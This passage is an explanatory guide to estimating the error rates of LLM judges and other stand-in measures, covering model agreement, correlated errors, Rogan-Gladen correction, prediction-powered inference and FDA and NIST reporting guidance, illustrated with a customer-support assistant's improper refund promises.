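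For some neural networks, the disagreement between two models can be used to estimate their error. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data, changing only random details such as the order of the images. The rate at which two such networks disagreed on new, unlabelled images was close to the error rate of either one, a relationship they call the generalization disagreement equality. The true error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

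They proved that it holds, on average over many trained copies, if the copies are well calibrated as a group. This means that when 70% of the copies choose a label, the label is correct 70% of the time. Suppose 70% of the copies would flag a conversation and 30% would pass it. Two copies picked at random disagree with this probability:

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

If "flag" is the correct label in 70% of such cases, a random copy passes a bad conversation with probability 0.3 × 0.7 and flags a good one with probability 0.7 × 0.3. Its total error rate is therefore also 0.42.

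Kirsch and Gal (2022) point out in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that checking whether the copies are calibrated on new data requires labels, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. They also found that calibration worsens as the copies disagree more, which is when an evaluator most needs the estimate. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the equality held approximately for many changes of image style but failed for some, such as when pretrained networks that had learned from photographs had to classify sketches.

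### Estimating accuracy on new data

Agreement-on-the-line needs a weaker condition, and an evaluator can partly check it without new labels. It uses labelled data of a familiar kind and unlabelled data of a new kind. Researchers had already noticed that if they plot many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on new data, the points often fall along a straight line. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that agreement between pairs of neural networks then falls along nearly the same line:

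z(accuracy on new data) = slope × z(accuracy on familiar data) + intercept

z(agreement on new data) = slope × z(agreement on familiar data) + intercept

Here z is the probit transform, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% so the points fit a line better. An evaluator can find the slope and intercept from the agreement rates, which need no labels, and then apply them to each model's known accuracy on familiar data.

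Suppose the company has several judges and labelled conversations from last year, but this year's customers write differently. Pairs of judges that agreed on 85% of last year's conversations agree on only 74% of this year's. If the slope is 1, the same shift would lower a judge's accuracy from 90% last year to about 81% this year.

Baek and colleagues compared this method with using the agreement rate itself as the accuracy estimate. The table gives each method's average error in percentage points.

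| New data | Agreement-on-the-line | Agreement rate alone |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10.1) | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10.2) | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| Cancer tissue (Camelyon17) | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 5.0 | 7.4 |

On the last two datasets, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line, so an evaluator without labels would have had a warning from the agreement results. The matching lines appeared for neural networks but not for other kinds of classifier, and the researchers don't claim that the pattern is universal.

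An evaluator can see a straight line and still get a biased estimate, because the lines for error and disagreement can have the same slope but different intercepts. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a simplified kind of neural network. It also shows that the pattern depends on which sources of randomness the two models share.

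This dependence matters for language models because developers often make several versions by lightly adjusting one pretrained model, and the versions share many of the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested this with models such as GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. When versions of one model differed only in the order or selection of their training data, they still agreed on new data even as their accuracy fell, so the method would overestimate their accuracy. For such versions, the method worked reliably only when each started with a different random final layer. On language tasks, it could also work with groups built from different pretrained models.

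### Agreement among current language models

The company can't apply that remedy to a commercial chat model because it can't retrain the model's final layer. Research on current models mostly tests the simpler idea that higher agreement goes with higher accuracy, and the results are mixed.

Agreement between models is sometimes a very good stand-in for accuracy. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5-Turbo and Qwen3.5-Plus inferred people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings. Settings where the models agreed more almost always had higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.98. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) had four models report which way the symbols on eye charts pointed. Agreement with the majority answer was close to accuracy at every level, from 97.2%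 agreement and 97.0% accuracy at the top to 44.2% and 43.0% near the bottom.

Other results are much worse. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, asked GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 to diagnose why students had made mistakes in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring. Cohen's kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 between pairs of models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 between each model and the agreed human labels. The models tended to diagnose a gap in the student's understanding even where the transcript gave too little evidence for any diagnosis. A newer Gemini model with the maximum reasoning setting did no better, at 0.59.

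The two human raters had a kappa of only 0.59 before they discussed their disagreements, so the models may be about as good as a single rater. But someone who saw only how well the models agreed with each other would have thought them considerably better. All three models also received the same rules and 17 worked examples, which may have made their answers more alike.

A model's agreement with itself is another common substitute for labels. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed data from 53 people who each asked OpenAI models a set of hard questions 50 times. The majority answer was more likely to be correct when the answers were more consistent, but the correlation was weak (0.20 to 0.59). On graduate-level multiple-choice questions, when GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was wrong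 in 36% of such cases. These are older models, but an exploratory check on three Claude models, up to Opus 4.7, found similar overconfidence in the strongest one.

The results differ partly because the studies addressed different questions. The favourable results come from comparing whole settings or models whose accuracy differs greatly, and agreement can track such large differences even when it is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is correct. Even when agreement correlates highly with accuracy, the two rates can differ. The company could reasonably use agreement to guess which of eight languages its judge handles worst, but not to announce that the judge is 90% accurate.

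Agreement probably depends on the tasks too. Models mostly converge on an answer that is clearly correct, but a question that invites a particular mistake can lead them all to the same wrong answer. In the eye-chart study, for example, the models tended to answer "right" when unsure, and on a chart where every symbol pointed right, that habit produced both agreement and correct answers.

### Models that make the same mistakes

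Models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Some of the overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

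This overlap distorts scores when one model's answers serve as the key for another. Suppose a judge is wrong on 200 of 1,000 four-option questions and a weaker model on 300, including 150 that both get wrong. Both are right on 650. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the 150, another 90 answers are marked correct, and the weaker model scores 74% although its true accuracy is 70%. If they had matched on only a third of the 150, the score would have been 70%, the same as the true accuracy.

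The judge scores a model better than itself too low, because it marks the model's correct answers wrong whenever its own answers are wrong. Suppose a stronger model is wrong on only 100 questions, 80 of which the judge also gets wrong. If the two again give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 80, the model scores about 83% instead of 90%. The gap between this model and the weaker one shrinks from 20 points to 9. Kim and colleagues found both patterns in real data, and the most inflated scores often belonged to models from the judge's own company.

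Using a judge from another company therefore doesn't remove the bias. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more pairs of models agree than their accuracy alone would produce. The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but the expected agreement comes from the models' accuracy rather than from how often each model gives each answer.

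For the two models that are each 80% accurate on yes-or-no questions, the expected agreement is 68%. If they agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It requires the correct answers, so evaluators can't use it on unlabelled data.

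Goel and colleagues then had nine judges decide, without an answer key, whether written answers from 39 models were correct. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

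The study shows a correlation but doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores. To test that, researchers would need to make a model less similar to the judge without changing its ability. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers. If that trend has continued, agreement among today's strongest models is weaker evidence than the same agreement among older models.

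Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because on a yes-or-no question one of the two models must be wrong. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a project in which language models translated software from one form to another. The team found the first faulty translation that had passed the project's checks because a second model, which they were trying for its lower cost, behaved differently on that code. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how unlikely a model's answer is according to a second model, and reports that this predicts errors better than the answering model's own uncertainty does.

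The company could use a second model this way to choose which conversations its reviewers read first. To avoid the flaw in discrepant resolution, the reviewers would also need to read a random sample of the conversations where the models agree.

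## Correcting a stand-in with a small set of true labels

Once reviewers have read some of the conversations, the company can use their verdicts to correct the judge's count on the rest. It needs a calibration set, meaning cases that both the judge and the reference standard (here, the reviewers) have labelled. The 1,000 conversations that the company used to compare judges A and B can serve as this set.

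### Working back from the judge's errors

In that set, judge B flagged 15 of the 20 bad conversations, a sensitivity of 0.75, and passed 955 of the 980 acceptable ones, a specificity of about 0.9745. Suppose it then reads 10,000 new conversations and flags 400, or 4%. Some of these flags are correct and the others are false alarms:

flag rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

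The only unknown is the true rate, so the company can solve for it:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For judge B this is 0.0145 / 0.7245, or 2%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The usual 95% interval around its raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate where the two kinds of error cancelled out. Their interval around the corrected score contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

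The corrected interval has to allow for chance in the calibration set as well as in the new conversations. Its width depends on this variance:

variance = [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − R)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + R² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

F is the flag rate on n new conversations, R is the corrected rate, and Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity. The calibration set contains m₀ acceptable conversations and m₁ bad ones. For judge B, the interval runs from about 0.5% to 3.5%. Scoring a million conversations instead of 10,000 would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity.

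The reviewers' own count, 20 in 1,000, has a narrower interval of 1.3% to 3.1%. If the new conversations are like the old ones, the company would do better to report that count and ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise than the human labels alone, assuming an unlimited supply of judged cases. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the correction is more precise only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. For a true rate of 2%, both would have to exceed 98%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was good enough to justify the correction on precision alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

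### When the new traffic is different

The correction is more useful when the true rate has changed, because it relies on the calibration set only for the judge's error rates, not for how common bad conversations were. If the true rate doubled to 4% and the judge's error rates stayed the same, judge B would flag about 5.4% and the formula would return 4%, while the reviewers' old count would still be 2%.

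The error rates can change too. Suppose more customers now ask about delayed refunds, and the assistant answers with polite assurances that judge B mistakes for promises. Its specificity falls from 0.9745 to 0.965, which is about one more false alarm per 100 acceptable conversations. If it still flags 4%, the true rate is:

(0.04 + 0.965 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.965 − 1) = 0.005 / 0.715 ≈ 0.7%

A company that kept using the old specificity would report 2%, nearly three times the true rate. An equally small fall in sensitivity would only move the corrected rate from 2% to 2.03%, because when bad conversations are rare, the correction depends almost entirely on how often the judge flags acceptable ones.

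The judge's output would not reveal this change, since it flags 4% either way. Reviewers would have to label new conversations, and would need about 2,400 acceptable ones for an 80% chance of detecting such a small drop in specificity. By then they would have measured the true rate directly. A specificity of 0.965 is also within the original calibration set's margin of error, so the company's estimate could be this wrong even if the traffic hadn't changed.

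A calibration set can go out of date when the customers, the assistant, the refund policy or the judge changes. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the length and style of replies may also affect a judge's errors. They suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long replies, correcting each group and then combining the results. This helps only with differences the evaluator thought to look for, and each group needs enough labels.

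### Prediction-powered inference

If reviewers can label a random sample of current traffic, the company doesn't need to estimate sensitivity and specificity at all. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the judge's average and add the average amount by which it was wrong on the labelled sample:

estimate = judge's average on all cases + average of (human label − judge's label) on the labelled sample

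A flag counts as 1 and a pass as 0. Suppose the company draws 11,000 conversations from this month's traffic and reviewers read a random 1,000 of them. Judge B flags 4% overall. In the sample it flags 40 and the reviewers flag 20, so the reviewers' rate is 2 percentage points lower than the judge's. Subtracting that difference from 4% gives an estimate of 2%.

The width of the interval depends mainly on how often the judge and the reviewers disagree. Judge B disagrees with them on 30 conversations in 1,000, although only 20 are bad, so its labels add more noise than they remove. A later version, called PPI++, deals with this by giving the judge a weight:

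estimate = human average on the sample + weight × (judge's average on the rest − judge's average on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight here is about 0.34. With 1,000 labelled conversations and 10,000 others, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' labels alone | 2% | ±0.9 points |
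| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 2% | ±1.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight 1 | 2% | ±1.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 2% | ±0.8 points |

The best-weighted estimate is about as precise as one based on 1,320 human labels alone, so using the judge's 10,000 verdicts means the reviewers have about 320 fewer conversations to label. That is a modest reduction, and a better judge would reduce the work further.

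The gain can be larger when the behaviour is common. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, used 568 conversations with AI agents. Experts had labelled 52.5% of them risky, and an LLM judge labelled 65.5% risky. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its kappa with the experts was 0.57, according to the *Case Study* in the documentation for GLIDE, the researchers' software. The researchers hid all but 100 of the expert labels, estimated the risk rate, and repeated this 1,000 times with different labels hidden. Combining the 100 labels with the judge's verdicts gave estimates as precise as 143 to 157 expert labels alone would give. The best result came from sampling separately within each field, such as finance or programming. Intervals based on the judge alone were narrower but rarely contained the true rate.

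### What the guarantee requires

Prediction-powered inference gives valid confidence intervals no matter how inaccurate the judge is, although a worse judge makes them wider. This guarantee depends on conditions that evaluators can easily violate.

The labelled cases must be a random sample of the population the company wants to describe. If reviewers read only conversations that led to complaints, the average difference won't apply to the others. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the chance of getting a label depends on the unknown outcome, every method tested is biased, including using the human labels alone. The company can sample some conversations more heavily than others if it sets the probabilities itself. For example, it could have reviewers read a random half of the flagged conversations and a random twentieth of the rest,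 then count each reviewed conversation twice if it was flagged and twenty times if it wasn't.

An old sample can give a wrong estimate even if it was random when the company drew it. Suppose the reviewers' 1,000 conversations date from a month when the true rate was 2%, and it is now 4%. Judge B flags 5.4%, the old average difference is still −2 points, and the original form of prediction-powered inference gives 3.4%. The sensitivity and specificity correction would give the right answer if the judge's error rates had stayed the same. If its specificity had changed, both methods would be wrong. The company should therefore use prediction-powered inference when it can label current traffic, and the older correction when it has to reuse old labels. Merad and colleagues say the condition evaluators most often violate is that the labelled and unlabelled cases match. Their own test couldn't reveal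 the effect of a mismatch because they drew the labelled cases at random from the same 568 conversations.

The judge must also be independent of the labels, so the company can't correct it with the same conversations it used to choose or improve the prompt. Song and colleagues tested this kind of reuse with a model that predicted house prices, and the resulting intervals were too narrow.

The usual interval formula needs a reasonably large sample too. Merad and colleagues suggest at least 50 labels as a rule of thumb, and a resampling method for smaller samples. Fifty is far too few for rare behaviour, because if 2% of conversations are bad, more than a third of random samples of 50 would contain none.

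### Ranking search systems

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) applies the method to search results and compares it with a live test. The task was to choose between versions of a shopping search for resellers in India, whose queries often mix Hindi and English. The control searched for each query as typed. One new version had a language model translate and correct the query first, and a second did the same but kept Indian terms such as "kurti" that appear in the product catalogue.

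The measure was the share of the top K products that were relevant. People label one product at a time but the measure applies to a whole query, so Divekar had to adapt the method. The judge gives each of the K products a probability of being relevant. The adapted method uses these probabilities to calculate the expected score over all 2ᴷ combinations of relevant and irrelevant products, which is only 16 when K is four, and then corrects it with the human labels in the usual way.

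Specialists labelled the results for 100 queries in two hours, and Claude 3 Sonnet judged the results for another 8,400. Divekar reports that the corrected estimates put the first new version ahead of the second, and both ahead of the control. The live test gave the same order, with the first version raising daily sales by 4.07% and the second by 1.74%.

The full paper, *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026), gives the estimates behind this claim, and they are less clear. The table shows each new version's percentage-point gain over the control when only fully relevant products count.

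| Estimate | First version, top result | Second version, top result | First version, top four | Second version, top four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 human-labelled queries alone | +4.0 | +2.0 | +4.6 | +2.5 |
| Judge's yes-or-no verdicts alone | +2.1 | +2.4 | +2.0 | +2.3 |
| Corrected estimate | +4.4 | +4.6 | +5.0 | +4.1 |

The first version does better on the corrected estimates for the top four results, and the second does better for the top result. Each version leads in three of the paper's six such comparisons, which use one, two or four results and a strict or loose definition of relevance. The gaps are at most 0.9 points, which is small for 100 labelled queries. The first version leads in all six when only the human labels are used. Divekar and Majumder write that the second version had looked better at first in their offline analysis.

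The live test supports the conclusion that both new versions beat the control, which every method predicted. It is weak evidence that the correction can tell two close competitors apart, and the company would have made the same choice without the judge.

### One calibration set for two models

The company may also want to compare two assistants, X and Y. Labelling only X's conversations is cheaper than labelling both, but using the judge's errors on X to correct both scores can bias the comparison if the judge makes different errors on Y. Suppose Y writes more plainly than X, so the judge raises fewer false alarms on Y's acceptable conversations. The judge's specificity is 0.9745 for X and 0.99 for Y, and its sensitivity is 0.75 for both.

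| Rate of improper promises | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Judge's flag rate | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| Corrected with X's error rates | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Corrected with each assistant's own error rates | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Y is the worse assistant, but the shared correction makes it look better than X by an even larger margin than the raw flags do. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows why. When both corrected rates use the same sensitivity and specificity, part of the formula cancels:

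difference in corrected rates = difference in flag rates / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The divisor, known as Youden's J, is between 0 and 1 for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. Dividing by it enlarges the difference between two models' flag rates but can't change its sign. If the raw flag rates rank the models in the wrong order, applying the same correction to both will leave them in the wrong order.

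Fiedler shows this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, was given each model's reasoning without the final answer and assessed whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. It accepted the reasoning behind 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The shared correction used labels for Qwen's answers only.

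| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Shared correction | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate corrections | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction turned a moderate error into a huge one, with an interval that excluded any lead for Gemma. Separate corrections removed this false confidence but were too imprecise to use, because J was only 0.09 for Gemma and dividing by such a small number magnifies every chance error. PPI++, with half as many labels per model as the separate corrections, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. Fiedler used a single random split of the questions, so the overstatement may be partly due to chance.

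This doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues, whose method assumes the judge's error rates are the same wherever the company applies them. Fiedler shows what happens when they differ between models. As an obvious safeguard, the company could measure J for each model and check that the two values are close, but this requires labels from both models, which removes much of the saving.

The check can also miss the problem. On mathematics questions, the J values for the two models were not significantly different, and the true gap was only 0.3 points in Gemma's favour. The shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The check is even weaker for rare behaviour. In the example of the two assistants, J is 0.72 for X and 0.74 for Y, and this small difference is enough to reverse their order. The company should compare the specificities directly and label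 some conversations from each assistant before it ranks them.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

Discrepant resolution also reduces the number of labels needed, but it can inflate the results. It rechecks only the cases where two methods disagree, since most cases where they agree are probably correct. The FDA shows how large the inflation can be with an example of 220 patients.

| New test | Older test | Patients | Have the disease | Don't have it |
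|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

An evaluator using discrepant resolution would apply the reference standard only to the 9 patients in the middle rows. The reference standard shows that the older test was wrong about 8 of them, so the evaluator changes only those 8 of the older test's results. The two tests now appear to agree on 219 of 220 patients, or 99.5%, up from 95.9%. If the evaluator treats the revised results as the truth, the new test seems to detect 45 of 46 sick patients, a sensitivity of 97.8%.

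The new test actually detects 44 of the 51 sick patients, or 86.3%. The difference comes mostly from the 6 sick patients in the bottom row, whom nobody rechecked because the tests agreed.

The revised agreement can't be lower than the original, because a recheck can remove disagreements but can't add any. The FDA points out that even settling disagreements by coin flip would improve it. Flipping a coin for each of the 9 disputes would raise agreement to about 98% on average, while adding no information about the patients.

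To estimate the true sensitivity, the evaluator must also recheck a random sample of the agreeing cases. A random third of the 171 double negatives would contain about 2 sick patients, which implies 6 in the whole group, but an estimate based on only 2 cases has a wide margin of error.

The support company would need a fairly large sample. In the earlier comparison with another vendor's model, both models passed 950 of 1,000 conversations. If reviewers read a random 300 of those and found no improper promise, the other 650 could still contain about seven, which is a lot when the expected total is around 20.

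Resolving disputes with the reference standard shows which method is right more often when the two differ. Using a third language model as the tiebreaker provides little or no usable evidence about accuracy.

### When there are no true labels

Without any labels from the reference standard, no formula can recover the true rate. If the judge flags 4% of conversations, the true rate could be 0%, if every flag is a false alarm, or 100%, if the judge misses 96% of bad conversations. Any single corrected figure would depend on the company's assumptions about the judge.

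The company can still calculate the true rates implied by plausible assumptions. The FDA recommends reporting a range of results under various models and assumptions when statistical models are used to estimate accuracy without a reference standard, and the same advice applies here. The table gives the true rate implied by a flag rate of 4%.

| Specificity | Sensitivity 0.60 | Sensitivity 0.75 | Sensitivity 0.90 |
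|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.97 | 1.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 0.98 | 3.4% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| 0.99 | 5.1% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| 1.00 | 6.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |

The table stops at a specificity of 0.96 because a better-than-chance judge with a lower specificity would flag more than 4%. The flag rate sets no other limits, so any others have to come from outside evidence, such as earlier checks of the same judge on similar conversations. If the company has good reason to think specificity is between 0.97 and 0.99 and sensitivity is between 0.60 and 0.90, it can report a range of 1.1% to 5.1%. This isn't a confidence interval, because nobody has estimated how likely the assumptions are to be right.

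The company can also work backwards from its decision. Suppose it will release the assistant only if the true rate is below 3%. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.75, meeting that threshold requires more than about 44% of the judge's flags to be false alarms. A reviewer could check that share by reading 100 flagged conversations. The sensitivity would remain an assumption, because the bad conversations the judge missed are among the 96% it passed, which the reviewer would not have read.

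## How to report a stand-in and its limits

The manager who decides whether to release the support assistant may see only one sentence about judge B, such as "the judge agrees with our reviewers 97% of the time". That is true of the 1,000 conversations described earlier, where the judge and the reviewers agreed on 970. But the manager can't tell from that sentence that the judge missed 5 of the 20 improper promises, that 25 of its 40 flags were false alarms, or that a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the reviewers 98% of the time.

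### The FDA's rules and the reasons for them

The FDA guidance grew out of a 1998 meeting of advisory panels on how manufacturers should report comparisons like this. In it, the FDA asks manufacturers to name the comparator, describe how they applied it, and explain why they chose it and what limitations that choice has. The same test can score differently against an obsolete standard and a current one, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows which one the manufacturer used.

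The company's description, "our reviewers", is too vague. A reader also needs to know which version of the refund policy the reviewers applied and whether the judge's verdicts influenced them, for example because they rechecked only the conversations the judge had flagged.

The next rule is to publish the full two-by-two table of counts, so that readers can calculate whichever statistic they need and catch mistakes. For example, the guidance gives the overall agreement in one case as "96.5% (532/572)", but 532 out of 572 is 93.0%. The table for that case shows 40 + 512 = 552 matches, so the percentage is right and the fraction is a misprint.

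The FDA wants positive and negative agreement reported as a pair because overall agreement always lies between them. It is an average of the two, weighted by how often the reviewers flag and pass:

0.02 × 75% + 0.98 × 97.4% ≈ 97%

When the behaviour is this rare, overall agreement nearly equals negative agreement. Positive and negative agreement each need a confidence interval, although the FDA points out that these intervals treat the comparator's results as fixed. For judge B, the interval of 53% to 89% around its positive agreement accounts for having only 20 bad conversations, but not for the chance that another team of reviewers would have flagged a different 20.

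Evaluators can keep cases the judge couldn't decide by calculating the results twice, as the FDA suggests, once with the unclear answers as positives and once as negatives. Suppose judge B answered "unclear" on 30 more conversations, and the reviewers flagged 6 of them. All 30 would count as positives in the first calculation and as negatives in the second.

| Treatment of the 30 unclear answers | Positive agreement | Negative agreement |
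|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 15 of 20 (75%) | 955 of 980 (97.4%) |
| Counted as flags | 21 of 26 (81%) | 955 of 1,004 (95.1%) |
| Counted as passes | 15 of 26 (58%) | 979 of 1,004 (97.5%) |

If staff will read every unclear conversation, the second row describes what will happen. If the software treats "unclear" as a pass, the third row does, and the judge will miss 11 of 26 bad conversations. Dropping the unclear answers gives a figure that matches neither arrangement.

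For similar reasons, the FDA asks how many cases the manufacturer planned to test, tested, analysed and left out. It also asks for separate results for people outside the test's intended population. If the company added 1,000 greetings typed by its engineers, and both the judge and the reviewers passed them all, overall agreement would rise from 97% to 98.5%, although the judge would be no better at assessing replies about refunds. Manufacturers who use stored specimens should describe them and explain how selective sampling limits the results. The same advice applies to anyone testing on old conversations.

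The FDA advises against calling agreement "sensitivity" without a reference standard, and the same advice applies to predictive values, such as the share of positive results that are correct. The company may call judge B's 75% a sensitivity if it states that the reviewers' decisions are its reference standard. But a second team flagged only 15 of the same 20 conversations, so the company would be safer using "agreement with our reviewers" in a report for outsiders.

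### What newer checklists add

Fiedler gives a seven-item checklist for reports that use LLM judges. It overlaps with the FDA's rules in asking for intervals and both of the judge's error rates. It also covers problems that arise when evaluators correct a judge's scores or use them to compare models:

- Reports should state whether a figure is the judge's raw output or a corrected estimate, and name the correction method.
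- They should explain what each interval covers, such as chance in the labelled cases, chance in the new cases or variation between runs of the judge.
- Comparisons of two models should disclose whether both corrections used the same calibration set, and give Youden's J for each model along with the difference between the two values.

The last item could have prevented the reversed ranking in Fiedler's biology example. The interval around the judge's J for Gemma's answers ran from −0.06 to 0.25, which includes zero, the value for a judge that does no better than chance. A reader who saw that interval would have had good reason to distrust the ranking.

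These diagnostics can reveal problems, but passing them doesn't prove that a result is sound. Fiedler acknowledges that they would miss a mismatch between the cases used for calibration and those the judge scores later. The checklist also omits unclear verdicts and dropped cases, so a company would benefit from using both lists.

Its last item is to weaken the claim when the diagnostics look bad. This takes more than adding a caveat. If a company wrote "Y makes fewer improper promises than X, although our judge may be unreliable for Y", most readers would still conclude that Y is better. If the evidence can't support the ranking, the company should write "we can't yet tell which assistant makes fewer improper promises".

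Both lists are for evaluators who compare labels on the same cases. A surrogate outcome needs different disclosure, because the measurement can be accurate and still mislead. CONSORT-Surrogate, published in 2024, extends a standard checklist for reporting randomised trials to trials whose main outcome is a surrogate. Researchers who follow it identify the outcome as a surrogate, justify using it and give the evidence that it is valid.

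In the heart-rhythm trials, a table showing how closely two ways of counting extra heartbeats agreed would not have revealed that the drugs were killing patients. If the support company judges a new version by complaints in the first week, it should explain in its report that complaints are a stand-in for whether customers stay. It should also include the record of earlier changes that affected both complaints and customer retention, or say that no such record exists.

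### What current AI guidance covers

*EvalCards* (2025), which proposes a standard reporting format, argues that reporting standards for language technology have lagged behind its evaluation. Official guidance is starting to appear, but much of it is still in draft or covers only part of the problem.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that the draft calls for confidence intervals or standard errors and for qualified claims that don't overgeneralise. Comments closed on 31 March, but in early December NIST's news page listed no final version.

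NIST's draft AI 800-2 deals with automated benchmarks, which NIST says cannot meet every evaluation objective. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) objects that the draft gives no guidance on when to evaluate a system again. That matters for a stand-in because an agreement figure can go out of date.

Two companion documents address related problems. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces AI 800-3, which warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks may rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different notions of performance or misstate uncertainty. A company could confuse two notions of performance by presenting the judge's score on 1,000 particular conversations as its score on all conversations of that kind. AI 800-4, which NIST (2026) published in March, covers monitoring after release. It mainly lists current practices and open problems,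 and records repeated calls for more guidance on field studies and incident monitoring. Evaluators therefore have little official guidance on how to check a stand-in against live use.

The newest draft, introduced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is about uplift, which is how much an AI system improves people's ability to do a task. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

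The international guidance from NAAIMES comes closer to requiring a named comparator. It tells evaluators to define exactly what they are measuring, state what they have excluded and consider whether the evaluation is meant to predict a real-world outcome or measure an abstract concept. It also warns that deciding to automate grading can lead evaluators to favour whatever a machine can score easily. But it does not cover how to interpret results, or evaluations of how likely a system is to behave in a certain way, such as those that measure the rate of improper refund promises.

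The first version of STREAM, a standard for AI model reports, is narrower still, covering chemical and biological evaluations. The company could borrow rules from all of these documents, but it would have to assemble its own report on a stand-in for refund decisions.

### How published evaluations handle their limits

OpenAI's deployment simulation study follows many of these rules. Williams and colleagues say their forecasts must match live traffic, and their method includes publishing the forecasts' errors. After release, they check whether any important new kind of misbehaviour appeared, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the predicted rates were. They note that all their rates come from fixed graders that may be imperfect, and that the live rates best represent the filtered traffic they kept.

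They also kept cases with zero rates in their descriptive results. To keep the ratio usable, they added 0.5 to every count and 1 to every total before dividing. A behaviour that never appeared in 100,000 simulated turns then counts as about 0.5 per 100,000, so a forecast that missed it completely stays in the average.

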